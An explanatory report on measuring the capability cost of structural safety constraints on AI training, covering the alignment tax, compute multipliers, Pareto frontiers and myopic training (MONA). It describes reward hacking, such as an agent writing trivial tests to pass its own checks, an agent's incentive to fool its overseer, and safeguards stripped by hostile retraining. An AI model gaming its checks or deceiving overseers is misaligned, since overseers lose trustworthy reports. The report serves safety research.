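# Estimating the Capability Cost of Structural Safety Constraints on Training

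## What is a structural safety constraint, and what does it cost?

A structural safety constraint is a limit that developers build into an AI model's training to make the model safer. It may restrict how far into the future outcomes count in training, how the model's internal numbers change, how many of those numbers can be nonzero, or what data the model learns from. Such a limit can make the model less capable. The capability cost is how much worse the model performs than an equally well tuned model trained without the constraint.

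Most of the models at issue are language models, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training, runs the model over a vast body of text and adjusts the weights so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. The training loss measures how poorly the model predicts these tokens. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, 2.30 if it was one tenth, and 0 if it was one. A model with a lower average loss predicts text better and is usually more capable.

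Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens, so training a model with 7 billion weights on 500 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²² operations. Canale notes in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) that loss falls as a power law in parameters, data and compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by roughly the same percentage, so a developer whose constrained model falls short can hope to make up the shortfall with more compute.

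Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model, now called an agent, takes actions such as writing an answer, running a program or playing a move. A scoring procedure returns a number, the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. On a task with many steps, ordinary reinforcement learning also credits each action with the rewards that follow later, so a late success can make an early move more likely.

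### Limits on training versus lessons in behavior

A structural safety constraint changes the training procedure. The more familiar kind of safety training targets behavior, so it leaves the procedure as it was and changes only which answers earn a good score. Developers show a finished model dangerous requests paired with polite refusals, or reward it for refusing, and it refuses more often.

One reason to use structural constraints is that behavioral training may change a model only superficially. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a "shallow alignment hypothesis", which holds that some safety training changes refusals more readily than the underlying knowledge and reasoning. The evidence fits the hypothesis in selected models but does not establish it for all. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct comparison, using models whose weights anyone can download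 and retrain. It reports that earlier behavioral safeguards fail within several hundred steps of hostile retraining. Models trained without most of the text on dual-use biology (legitimate science that could also help someone make a weapon) resisted up to 10,000 steps, but they could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt.

The two kinds of safety measure also call for different measurements. For behavioral training, *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the cost as

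Δ = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe),

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre stands for the weights before safety training and θ_safe for the weights after it. One model sits the tests twice. A model that never saw certain documents has no earlier, unfiltered version to test, so the developer has to train a second model without the constraint and keep everything else equal. O'Brien and colleagues did this with care: having removed documents, they let the filtered models pass over some of the remaining text again, so that every model trained on the same 550 billion tokens. Otherwise a smaller quantity of data, and not the missing subject, might have explained a lower score. The need for a second training run makes the cost of a structural constraint expensive to learn, and for the largest models perhaps prohibitively so.

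Five constraints recur in the research on this question.

A short optimization horizon limits how many future steps can influence the training of an action. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains each action only on rewards that arrive immediately or soon after, which is called myopic optimization. It supplies foresight through an approval reward, which is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be.

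Differentially private training limits how much any one example can influence each update to the weights, then adds noise to the update. Someone who studies the finished model can then learn very little about whether a particular person's record was in the data.

A model has sparse weights when training forces most of its weights to zero. In the sparsest models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), only about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero. Each part of the network then connects to few others, so researchers can trace how the model carries out a simple task.

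Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A readable-reasoning constraint keeps training from pushing that reasoning into a form that overseers cannot check. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides readable reasoning into legibility (a person can follow the text) and coverage (the text contains all the reasoning the answer needed).

Withheld data is text on a dangerous subject that developers remove before pretraining. The resulting model lacks the knowledge in that text, whereas behavioral training leaves the knowledge in place and trains the model not to share it.

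Readable reasoning is a borderline case because a developer may enforce it through the reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for the model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with a bonus for reasoning that did not mix languages. Readable reasoning still belongs with the other four constraints because the bonus depends on the form of the reasoning, regardless of the answer.

### The alignment tax

"Alignment tax" is the older and broader name for the cost of safety. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what people want from it. The idea began as a claim about development time. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that making an advanced AI safe requires extra code and testing, and prevents developers from doing everything the fastest way. He put the added time at a minimum of 50 percent or two years, whichever was less.

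The phrase *alignment tax* came later. Wiktionary traces it to an August 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, with credit to Yudkowsky for the idea. Christiano had in mind a gap in competence more than a delay. A user might have to choose between an AI that robustly tries to do what the user wants and a more capable one, and the tax was "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The published version of the talk, *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), then discusses ways to reduce it.

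In 2022 researchers began measuring the alignment tax by comparing test scores. When OpenAI used human feedback to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions, scores on some public language tests fell. Canale recounts that mixing pretraining updates back in greatly reduced these drops. Most later work also measures the tax as the difference between two benchmark scores. In *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (2026), Young complains that researchers use the term loosely for any loss of capability and had never defined it mathematically.

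The term is still broad in other respects. The LessWrong wiki's entry, *Alignment Tax*, warns that the word "tax" can mislead, because the cost may include developers' time, extra compute or lower performance as well as money. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses "safety tax" for both the difficulty of implementing a technique and the capability it removes. These costs are hard to add up, because a method that takes one engineer a month and leaves the model's performance intact has little in common with one that takes an afternoon and halves the model's score.

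Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, described three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), a post that is still the usual reference. A performance tax is the drop in a given capability from the unaligned model to the aligned one. It can be negative, since alignment training sometimes raises scores. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, such as researchers' time, compute and pay for human feedback. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to get from a pretrained model to a sufficiently aligned one. This was about nine months for GPT-3 and had fallen to about three by the time he wrote.

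This report covers the performance tax and the training compute that would offset it. A developer who trains longer to recover lost performance turns a performance tax into a development tax, a connection that Leike's division between the two can obscure. Leike also observed that most of InstructGPT's development cost did not depend on the size of the model. We should not expect the same of a structural constraint on pretraining, because it acts on every update. If it makes training less efficient, the extra compute needed grows with the size of the training run.

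Evan Hubinger had drawn a similar line two years earlier from the developer's side. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, judged each proposal partly on whether anyone could afford to use it. Training competitiveness is the question of whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could carry out the training without throwing the lead away. Performance competitiveness is the question of whether the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. A proposal to train agents in rich, lifelike environments may fail on training competitiveness, because collecting the experience is slow and costly. A different proposal trains a model to imitate a person who can consult the model itself. It would fail on performance competitiveness if hard problems need flashes of insight that no amount of such consultation can reproduce. (AI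 Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* divides the ground into performance, cost and date, which matches Leike's list more closely.)

For a structural constraint, the distinction depends on whether extra compute closes the gap. If doubling the compute yields an equally good model, the constraint threatens only training competitiveness, and a developer with enough money or time can accept it. If no affordable amount of compute is enough, the product itself is worse. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their sparse models have both problems, since they are extremely inefficient to train and run and are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

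### Observed reward and intended performance

All of this assumes that the scores fairly measure what the model can do, which may not be true in reinforcement learning. Suppose a call center pays its staff a bonus for every call they close. The number of closed calls is the observed reward, the score that the bonus encourages staff to raise. The number of callers whose problems are solved is the intended performance. Some staff discover that they can close more calls by hanging up on difficult callers, so the number of closed calls stops being a good measure of solved problems. The manager then changes the telephones so that only the caller can end a call. Closed calls fall and solved problems rise, but anyone who looks only at closed calls will conclude that the new telephones made the staff worse at their work.

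Reward hacking is getting a high observed reward through behavior the designers did not want, and it happens in the training of large models. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a case where the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. A constraint that blocks the hack will lower the observed reward and, for the same reason, may raise performance on the intended task.

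Farquhar and colleagues produced this pattern. Their agent, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote tests for a small program and then wrote the program, and part of its reward depended on passing its own tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, collected a high reward, and did poorly on good tests that the researchers had held back. With the short horizon, the agent earned a lower reward but did better on the held-back tests. Farquhar and colleagues say the lower reward is true more or less by definition, since the constrained agent does not optimize total reward. A fall in observed reward is therefore very weak evidence of a capability cost when the reward is open to hacking.

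When the reward is accurate, the same fall is a real loss. In Go, for example, the reward is for winning, which is also the aim. AlphaGo once played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked to experts like a blunder but proved to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent with their constraint would be unlikely to find such a move, because no human overseer would have approved of it in advance. Whether a constraint reduces capability therefore depends partly on how good the reward was, and finding out requires a test that training did not use.

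### Trade-offs and the Pareto frontier

Suppose that a developer has trained three models and measured each on 100 general questions and in 100 safety trials.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Trials passed safely |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 |
| B | 84 | 80 |
| C | 80 | 70 |

B is both more capable and safer than C, so nobody should choose C. Either A or B could be a reasonable choice, because one is safer and the other is more capable. A and B make up the Pareto frontier, the set of best available trade-offs, where gaining safety requires giving up capability and vice versa.

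The example also shows how poor tuning can distort an estimate. Moving from A to B loses 6 correct answers and gains 20 safe trials. An experimenter who tuned the constrained model badly and got C would report a loss of 10 answers for a gain of 10 trials, and would attribute the whole loss to the constraint when poor tuning caused part of it. A badly tuned baseline would instead make the estimated loss too small. Canale avoids a related confusion by defining capability cost as the capability a model loses in reaching a fixed safety level. With the target at 80 safe trials, the capability cost in the example is 6 answers, and a stricter target might well increase it.

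Developers can move along a frontier or push the whole frontier outward. Gao and colleagues did both. When they held the total number of weights constant and forced more of them to zero, the models became easier to interpret but their loss rose, which moved them along the frontier. Using larger models pushed the frontier outward, giving better combinations of interpretability and loss. Farquhar and colleagues describe a frontier between an agent's capacity for novel excellence and the strength of the evidence that its actions do good, but neither quantity has a ready-made scale.

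Young has derived an equation for the frontier. Let ΔS be the gain in safety, ΔC the change in capability, B the distance that training may shift the model's internal representations, and α the angle between the direction of shift that improves safety and the direction that improves capability. Then the best attainable gain is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

At 90 degrees, the largest gain in safety, B, leaves capability unchanged. At 0 degrees, the equation reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together, and Young seems mistaken in calling this case an unavoidable trade-off. The safest attainable model loses capability only when the angle is greater than 90 degrees. Young's "tax rate", which for a single capability is the square of cos α, has the same value at 0 degrees as at 180, so it measures how entangled safety and capability are but not whether the entanglement helps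 or hurts. The derivation also concerns limited shifts from an existing model. A constraint that shapes the weights from the first step of pretraining has no such starting point, so its effect on capability has to be measured by experiment.

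## In what units should the cost be measured?

The cost of a structural constraint is the difference between a model trained with it and one trained without it. Researchers have stated that difference as a drop in benchmark score, a gap in loss, a ratio of training compute, or the distance between two Pareto frontiers. The choice of unit matters because a cost that stays constant with scale in one unit can grow in another.

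### Benchmark scores

The easiest cost to understand is a drop in score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, but a point does not always represent the same amount of capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no interval scale, on which every unit would represent the same amount of improvement. Suppose a constraint lowers one model's score from 90 percent to 85 and another's from 55 to 50. Both lose five points, but the stronger model now makes 50 percent more errors, while the weaker one makes about 11 percent more. The scores alone are not enough to determine which model lost more capability.

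Comparing different benchmarks is harder still, because there is no natural way to convert a gain on one into an equivalent gain on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) ask how 10 percent more accuracy on a mathematics test compares with 10 percent more on a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

Benchmarks also work badly on small models, which are the only ones that most researchers can afford to train twice. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They gave exam questions only to the largest, because in early trials the smaller baselines had scored too poorly to show whether the filtering had worked.

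### Loss

Every language model, however small, has a loss that falls smoothly during training, which makes loss a sensitive measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes it as a common yardstick for AI developers. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.) Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards progress in predicting text as the main source of new abilities.

Losses per token are comparable only if both models divide text into tokens in the same way. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, so each has a total loss of 300. If one model divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 3 and 2, although they predict the passage equally well. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) raises this objection to comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, whose models use more tokens per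 word. An experimenter who trains both models can avoid the problem by using the same tokenizer for both.

Differences in training data are harder to remove. A model has lower loss on text that resembles its training data, so Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared models trained on different datasets using benchmark scores instead of loss, even though the scores are noisier. Any constraint that withholds data creates the same problem. Average loss over all kinds of text would mix the intended removal of dangerous knowledge with unintended damage elsewhere, so researchers have to measure loss separately on each subject.

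Pretraining loss also doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replies to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss is an excellent research tool but does not depend on that later stage. The Chinese blogger 极客慢生活 (2026) relays Anthropic's figures in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*. OpenAI's models GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A short optimization horizon in reinforcement learning does not change the pretraining loss, whatever its effect on the finished model, so an unchanged loss is no evidence that this constraint has no capability cost.

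Even where loss is the right measure, the size of a gap is hard to interpret. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Data Filtering* that going from a loss of 10 to 9 takes far less data and compute than going from 3 to 2. A model with a loss of 10 is close to guessing at random, and almost any training helps it. A gap in loss therefore needs to be converted into something a developer pays for, such as compute.

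### The compute multiplier

The compute multiplier is the compute used to train a constrained model divided by the compute the baseline needs to reach the same loss. If the multiplier is 2, half of the constrained model's compute went to making up for the constraint.

Calculating it requires a scaling law for the baseline, a formula fitted to the losses of several unconstrained models of different sizes. A common form is

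L(C) = E + A·C^(−b),

where C is the training compute and L(C) the resulting loss. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes, because even a perfect predictor cannot know exactly which word a writer will choose next. The constant A sets the height of the curve and the exponent b sets how fast it falls. The reducible loss, r, is the part that training can still remove:

r = L(C) − E = A·C^(−b).

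Suppose that the constrained model, trained with the same compute C, has a loss higher by g. The baseline would have reached that higher loss with some smaller amount of compute, C′, for which

A·C′^(−b) = r + g.

Dividing this equation by the one for r removes A and leaves (C/C′)^b = (r + g)/r. The multiplier, M, is then

M = C/C′ = (1 + g/r)^(1/b).

The multiplier depends on the gap as a share of the reducible loss, and a small exponent b greatly magnifies that share. If b = 0.05 (so 1/b = 20) and the reducible loss is 1.0, a constraint that adds 0.05 to the loss has a multiplier of 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7. At constant prices, a developer who spent $100 million training the constrained model could have trained an equally good unconstrained one for about $38 million.

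When both models have 10,000 times the compute, the baseline's reducible loss falls to 10,000^(−0.05), or 0.63. If the gap is still 0.05, it is now 8 percent of that loss, and the multiplier is about 4.6.

| Compute, relative to the first case | Baseline's reducible loss | Gap in loss | Compute multiplier | Extra compute the constrained model needs to match the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 2.7× | 2.8× |
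| 100 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 3.4× | 3.7× |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 4.6× | 5.2× |

Measured in compute, the cost grows with scale, even though the gap between the two loss curves stays constant. A researcher who plotted only the losses might report that the cost does not change. For the multiplier to stay at 2.7, the gap would have to shrink along with the reducible loss, to about 0.03 in the last row.

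The multiplier in the fourth column compares the constrained model with a baseline that reaches the same quality using less compute. The final column shows how much more compute the constrained model would need to match the baseline's original quality. Davidson and colleagues point out that these two definitions agree only if the ratio is the same at every scale. Here they diverge, because a constant gap amounts to a higher irreducible loss for the constrained model. Once the baseline's loss falls below that irreducible loss, no amount of compute lets the constrained model catch up, although the multiplier is still finite. Both are worth reporting, since only the final column bears directly on whether a developer can recover the lost performance by adding compute.

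The multiplier is only as reliable as the scaling law used to calculate it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted an exponent of 0.093 to small models of the Transformer design that most language models now use. They also cite an exponent of 0.154 from a study by Hoffmann and colleagues, which used different data and a different tokenizer. A 5 percent rise in reducible loss gives a multiplier of 1.7 with the first exponent and 1.4 with the second, compared with 2.7 in the worked example. Multipliers from laboratories that use different data are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same constraint.

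The multiplier also depends on the estimate of irreducible loss. Gundlach and colleagues use 1.9 and list other estimates from about 1.7 to 2.0. With a baseline loss of 2.9, an irreducible loss of 1.9 gives the reducible loss of 1.0 used in the worked example. Lowering the irreducible loss to 1.7 while keeping b = 0.05 reduces the multiplier from 2.7 to 2.3. Shilov and colleagues fitted a curve with no irreducible loss. This causes little error within the range of sizes they trained, but the curve becomes less trustworthy further outside that range.

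### Percentages and compute-equivalent gains

Some researchers state the cost as a percentage. Shilov and colleagues say that the baseline could have matched a given model with "X% less compute". If p is that percentage written as a fraction, the multiplier is

M = 1/(1 − p).

Using 50 percent less compute corresponds to a multiplier of 2, 95 percent less to 20, and 99 percent less to 100. Percentages make large penalties look similar, so 95 and 99 percent seem close even though their multipliers differ fivefold. Rathi and Radford's most effective filter had a multiplier of about 7,000 on medical text, or about 99.99 percent. For small penalties the two units nearly match, since 5 percent less compute is a multiplier of 1.05. A negative penalty means that the constrained model did better than the baseline, and the multiplier is below 1.

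Very large multipliers are often extrapolated. Shilov and colleagues fitted their curve to four baselines with 34 million to 254 million weights, each trained on 20 tokens per weight. By the usual estimate, the smallest baseline took about 2 percent as much compute as the largest. A 95 percent penalty, which is a multiplier of 20, falls within that range, but a 99 percent penalty, which is a multiplier of 100, corresponds to a smaller baseline than any they trained and is therefore a rougher figure.

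Davidson and colleagues had already used compute to price improvements. They call their measure the compute-equivalent gain and calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute and the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute, C′, that a model without the improvement would need to match the improved one.
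4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means that the improvement helps as much as multiplying training compute by five. For a harmful constraint, C′ is smaller than C, so the gain is below 1. The gain is the reciprocal of the compute multiplier, so a constraint with a multiplier of 2.7 has a compute-equivalent gain of 0.38.

Measuring a constraint's cost in the same unit as ordinary technical progress lets a developer compare the two. Patel and Han estimate that better model designs and training recipes published from 2019 to 2025 brought a 3.7-fold gain in compute efficiency for training runs of 10¹⁹ operations, and that better data brought a 12-fold gain. At that scale, a constraint with a multiplier of 2.7 would cancel most of the six years' progress in model design and training recipes, but much less of the progress in data.

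Multiplying the costs of several constraints together may give the wrong total. Gundlach and colleagues found that multiplying the separate gains from a set of improvements predicted a total of 21.7, but a model with all of them together showed a gain of only 7.9. Two constraints that each double the compute may likewise raise it less than fourfold in combination, or more than fourfold if they interfere with each other. Measuring their combined cost requires a run with both.

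Davidson and colleagues allow any measure of performance, not only loss. A researcher can therefore estimate the cost of a constraint on reinforcement learning by training the baseline with several amounts of compute and finding where its task score matches the constrained model's. This works only if the baseline improves with compute. On a task where extra compute hardly helps, even a trivial difference in score produces a huge multiplier. Reward hacking can leave the multiplier undefined, because if more training makes the baseline better at exploiting its reward and worse at the intended task, it may never match a constrained model that does not hack. In that case, the researcher should report the two scores instead.

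The multiplier also doesn't cover the cost of using the finished model. Davidson and colleagues rightly list this cost separately, since one technique in their survey cost almost nothing to train but made each answer about 200 times as expensive. Sparse models also need separate figures for training and use, because they are inefficient in both.

### Cost at a fixed level of safety

Most constraints can be made stronger or weaker, for example by changing the amount of noise or the share of the data that the developer removes. At a weak enough setting, almost any constraint reduces capability very little. Suppose method P has a multiplier of 1.2 and passes 60 of 100 safety trials, while method Q has a multiplier of 3 and passes 90. If P's multiplier rises to 5 when its setting is strong enough to pass 90 trials, anyone who needs 90 should choose Q.

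This is why Canale's definition fixes the safety level first. Measured in compute, the cost of reaching a required safety level s is the smallest compute multiplier among the constraint's settings that reach s. Finding it requires trying many settings and tracing the whole frontier.

Rathi and Radford compared two ways of filtering medical knowledge out of training data. One removes whole documents, and the other removes only the medical tokens within them. They varied the strictness of each filter so that it removed between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens, trained a model with 521 million weights at each setting, and plotted loss on medical text against loss on biology, a neighboring subject they wanted to keep. When the two methods damaged medical knowledge equally, token filtering damaged biology knowledge less. Comparing the methods at one arbitrary setting each could have given the opposite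 impression.

The distance between frontiers is the most informative of the four measures, but it takes the most compute because every point requires a training run. It also has no unit of its own. Rathi and Radford measure it as a difference in biology loss, which is as hard to interpret as any other gap in loss, though a scaling law can convert it into compute. A single number may not be enough, because if two frontiers cross, each method sacrifices less capability over part of the range. A frontier also requires a usable measure of safety. Loss on medical text is a fair proxy for missing knowledge, but many constraints have no comparable measure of the danger they are supposed to reduce.

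Shilov and colleagues tested a method that confines biology knowledge to a designated part of the network and then deletes that part. To trace their frontiers with less compute, they measured each model repeatedly during one training run instead of training a new model for every point. At any given loss on general topics, their method had removed more biology knowledge than filtering had. Among the finished models, however, neither method was better on both measures. Deletion reached a multiplier of 100 on biology, against 20 to 25 for the filters, but it slightly worsened performance on general topics, while the filters did not. The finished models are stronger evidence than measurements from the middle of a run.

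### What a fair comparison needs

A badly run experiment gives an unreliable estimate even when the unit is well chosen. The requirements below are ordinary good practice, but failing to meet any one of them can change a multiplier enough to reverse a conclusion.

1. Both models should have the same training compute, as in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. Shilov and colleagues also trained every model for the same number of steps, so the filtered models spent the steps saved on biology learning more about other subjects. This is why filtering slightly improved them on general topics. Counting steps is enough only if each step takes the same work. Where a constraint makes steps slower, researchers should count operations.

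2. Researchers should tune both models with equal care, and judge them at the end of training. The best evidence comes from research on optimizers, the procedures that turn a model's errors into changes to its weights. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten alternatives to the standard optimizer, several of which their inventors had advertised as up to twice as fast. Tuning one setting of a widely used baseline, the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights), made the baseline itself up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned baseline, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the advantage of the best fell to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion weights. An equally neglected baseline could hide a constraint with a multiplier of 2. Copying the baseline's settings into the constrained model causes the opposite error,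 because even similar optimizers had very different best settings; noise added for privacy calls for retuning too. Wen and colleagues also found that rankings could flip late in training, as the learning rate fell.

Equal care is hard in practice. Gundlach and colleagues say that the field took many years to learn how to scale Transformers well. Researchers have not given a new constraint that much attention, so early estimates of its cost are more likely to be too high than too low, provided the baseline is good.

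3. The baseline should be the model that the developer would otherwise build. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can seem to improve exponentially against an old design and not at all against a newer one. They put the gain from "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token, at about twofold. A constraint that is free on an ordinary network but cannot work with mixture of experts would then cost a developer who uses that design a factor of two.

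4. Each result should come from several runs with different random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights, and changing it changes the result a little. Shilov and colleagues averaged three runs, and Patel and Han also used several seeds. Small errors matter because the exponent magnifies them. In the worked example, an error of 0.01 in the loss would make a free constraint appear to have a multiplier of 1.2. A claim that a constraint costs 5 or 10 percent more compute needs very precise losses behind it.

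5. The test should measure intended performance and stay out of training. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the training behind InstructGPT was worth more than 3,900 times the compute when people rated the answers, which is what the training had optimized. On many standard language tests, it was worth nothing. The measure must also be one that the constraint does not act on directly. One of Rathi and Radford's methods tells the model to ignore its errors on medical tokens, so a high loss on those tokens is partly built in, and they added exam questions and written answers as a check. Choosing the tests before seeing any results keeps researchers from picking the ones that flatter their method.

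6. The tasks should be hard enough that neither model scores near the maximum. If both get 98 percent, the test would miss even a large loss of ability on harder problems. Near the maximum, extra compute also stops raising the baseline's score, so there is no slope from which to calculate a multiplier. Tasks that neither model can do are just as uninformative. The useful range lies between, and because it moves upward as models improve, a test that revealed the cost at one scale may reveal nothing at the next.

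## What does myopic training cost?

In the main experiments so far, myopic training lowered observed reward, while intended performance rose or stayed as high as the rules of the task allowed. These experiments showed no loss of capability, but they were small, and none included a good long-term strategy that myopic training might have ruled out.

### From ordinary reinforcement learning to MONA

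Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) by changing the objective of ordinary reinforcement learning, the quantity that training is meant to maximize.

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, and the agent's situation at each step is its state (in Go, the position on the board). Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action that maximizes

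r₀ + E[γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … + γⁿ·rₙ].

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward one step later, and rₙ the reward at the end of the episode. E is an average over the ways the episode might go. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because the formula includes later rewards, training can reinforce an early action even if nobody understands why it works.

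Myopic optimization deletes the later terms and maximizes r₀ alone, as if γ were 0. An agent that learned chess this way would never see a reason to give up a piece now for a win later, unless r₀ itself took account of the future. MONA therefore adds the approval reward, A₀, and maximizes

r₀ + A₀.

The overseer who supplies A₀ may be a person, a team or another model, but must not observe what the action led to.

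Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Correct tests earn the same reward whether they are thorough or trivial, but trivial ones are easier to pass. The overseer gives some approval for tests that cover the whole problem, and γ is 1.

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: reward for correct tests | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Step 1: approval for coverage | 0.3 | 0 |
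| Step 2: reward for passing the tests | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary objective without approval | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary objective with approval | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| MONA objective at step 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training favors the trivial tests. Adding approval alone does not change this, because the easy reward at step 2 still outweighs the approval. MONA favors the thorough tests because nothing that happens at step 2 affects how the agent learns to act at step 1.

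The fifth row of the table resembles an older idea, process supervision, which gives feedback on each step of a model's work rather than only on the final result. Uesato and colleagues proposed step-level feedback for mathematical word problems in 2022. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues found that checking every step worked better than checking only the outcome, a result that *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites. However, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step-level feedback can make training less stable and reasoning needlessly long.

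Farquhar and colleagues argue that process supervision does not necessarily prevent reward hacking. If later rewards still reinforce earlier steps, as they do in ordinary reinforcement learning but not in MONA, the agent learns a process that looks good and also earns a high final reward, by hacking if necessary.

MONA also forbids the overseer to base approval on outcomes, which makes approval harder to produce. *Inducing Process Supervision* trains a model to judge individual steps using only labels of whether whole solutions were right. Those labels are easy to collect, but the rule against using outcomes seems to exclude such a judge. The developer has to get forecasts from people or models instead, and the time and compute this takes are part of what Leike calls the development tax.

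### Longer horizons, and what the agent has reason to control

Between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning lies a version with a window of m further steps. It maximizes

E[r₀ + γ·r₁ + … + γᵐ·rₘ + Aₘ₊₁].

The agent learns to plan within the window and depends on the overseer for whatever comes after it. A low discount factor also shortens an agent's horizon, but it only shrinks distant rewards, while the window excludes them. However, rewards beyond the window still shape how the agent acts at later steps, and those actions affect the rewards inside the window. Farquhar and colleagues find this effect hard to predict, but probably less dangerous than optimizing for the distant rewards directly.

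The size of a step matters as much as the number of steps. A step might be one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. An agent with larger steps can do more, both clever and harmful, before anyone evaluates it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately. For a system far more capable than people, that step could be very short.

The MONA paper also proves a theorem about which events each kind of training gives the agent a reason to influence. The proof uses a causal influence diagram, in which an arrow runs from each event to the events that directly depend on it. The agent has a "control incentive" on an event if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that event, to a reward that its training counts. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the action affects the next state, and each state affects its own reward and the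 state after it, so the agent has a control incentive on all later states and rewards. Under MONA, it has one only on the state that the action directly produces and on the two rewards for that action, r₀ and A₀.

Since A₀ is on the list, a MONA agent still has a reason to fool its overseer about its current action, but no reason to use this step to prepare to fool the overseer later. The theorem covers only incentives, so a MONA agent could still carry out a multi-step hack by accident if the first move looked good for other reasons.

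### Where the cost comes from

Two further proofs show that the cost depends on the overseer's foresight. Write V* for the highest expected reward that any agent could earn on a task. In the first proof, the approval reward equals the future reward that the best possible agent could expect after the action. MONA then produces an agent that earns V*, so the constraint costs nothing. In the second, the approval reward equals the future reward that some expert could expect, and MONA produces an agent at least as good as the expert. Together they give

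V_expert ≤ V_MONA ≤ V*,

so the loss, V* − V_MONA, can be no greater than V* − V_expert. With a nearly perfect expert there is almost nothing to lose. AlphaGo's apparent blunder against Lee Sedol, known as Move 37, shows how large the gap can be.

The bound assumes that training finds the best agent for its objective and that the overseer forecasts the expert's future reward exactly. A real overseer's forecasts will contain errors, so the loss may exceed the bound. But the bound overstates the capability cost where the reward is flawed, because V* counts observed reward, and some of the gap between the expert and the best possible agent then consists of hacks that nobody wanted.

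If approval carried no information, the loss could grow with the length of the task. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) analyzes agents that look k steps ahead in a task of H steps, when the decisive rewards come just after those k steps. In the worst case, the shortfall grows in proportion to H/(k + 1). For an agent that looks 4 steps ahead, that ratio is 20 in a 100-step task and 200 in a 1,000-step task. The result concerns planning when an agent acts rather than training, but it suggests that avoiding a large loss on long tasks depends heavily on how informative approval is.

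Long-horizon training is also inefficient when only the final outcome earns a reward. *h1* (2025) points out that the useful training signal then depends on how often the agent succeeds, and that direct training becomes exponentially less efficient as tasks get longer. An agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes a 10-step task 35 percent of the time, but a 50-step task only 0.5 percent of the time, or about once in 200 attempts. An overseer who approves good steps gives the agent something to learn from on every attempt. Myopic training might therefore produce a better agent for the same compute budget, which would mean a compute multiplier below 1. For a fair comparison, though, the baseline would also need either the same step-level feedback or a curriculum that moves from short problems to long ones.

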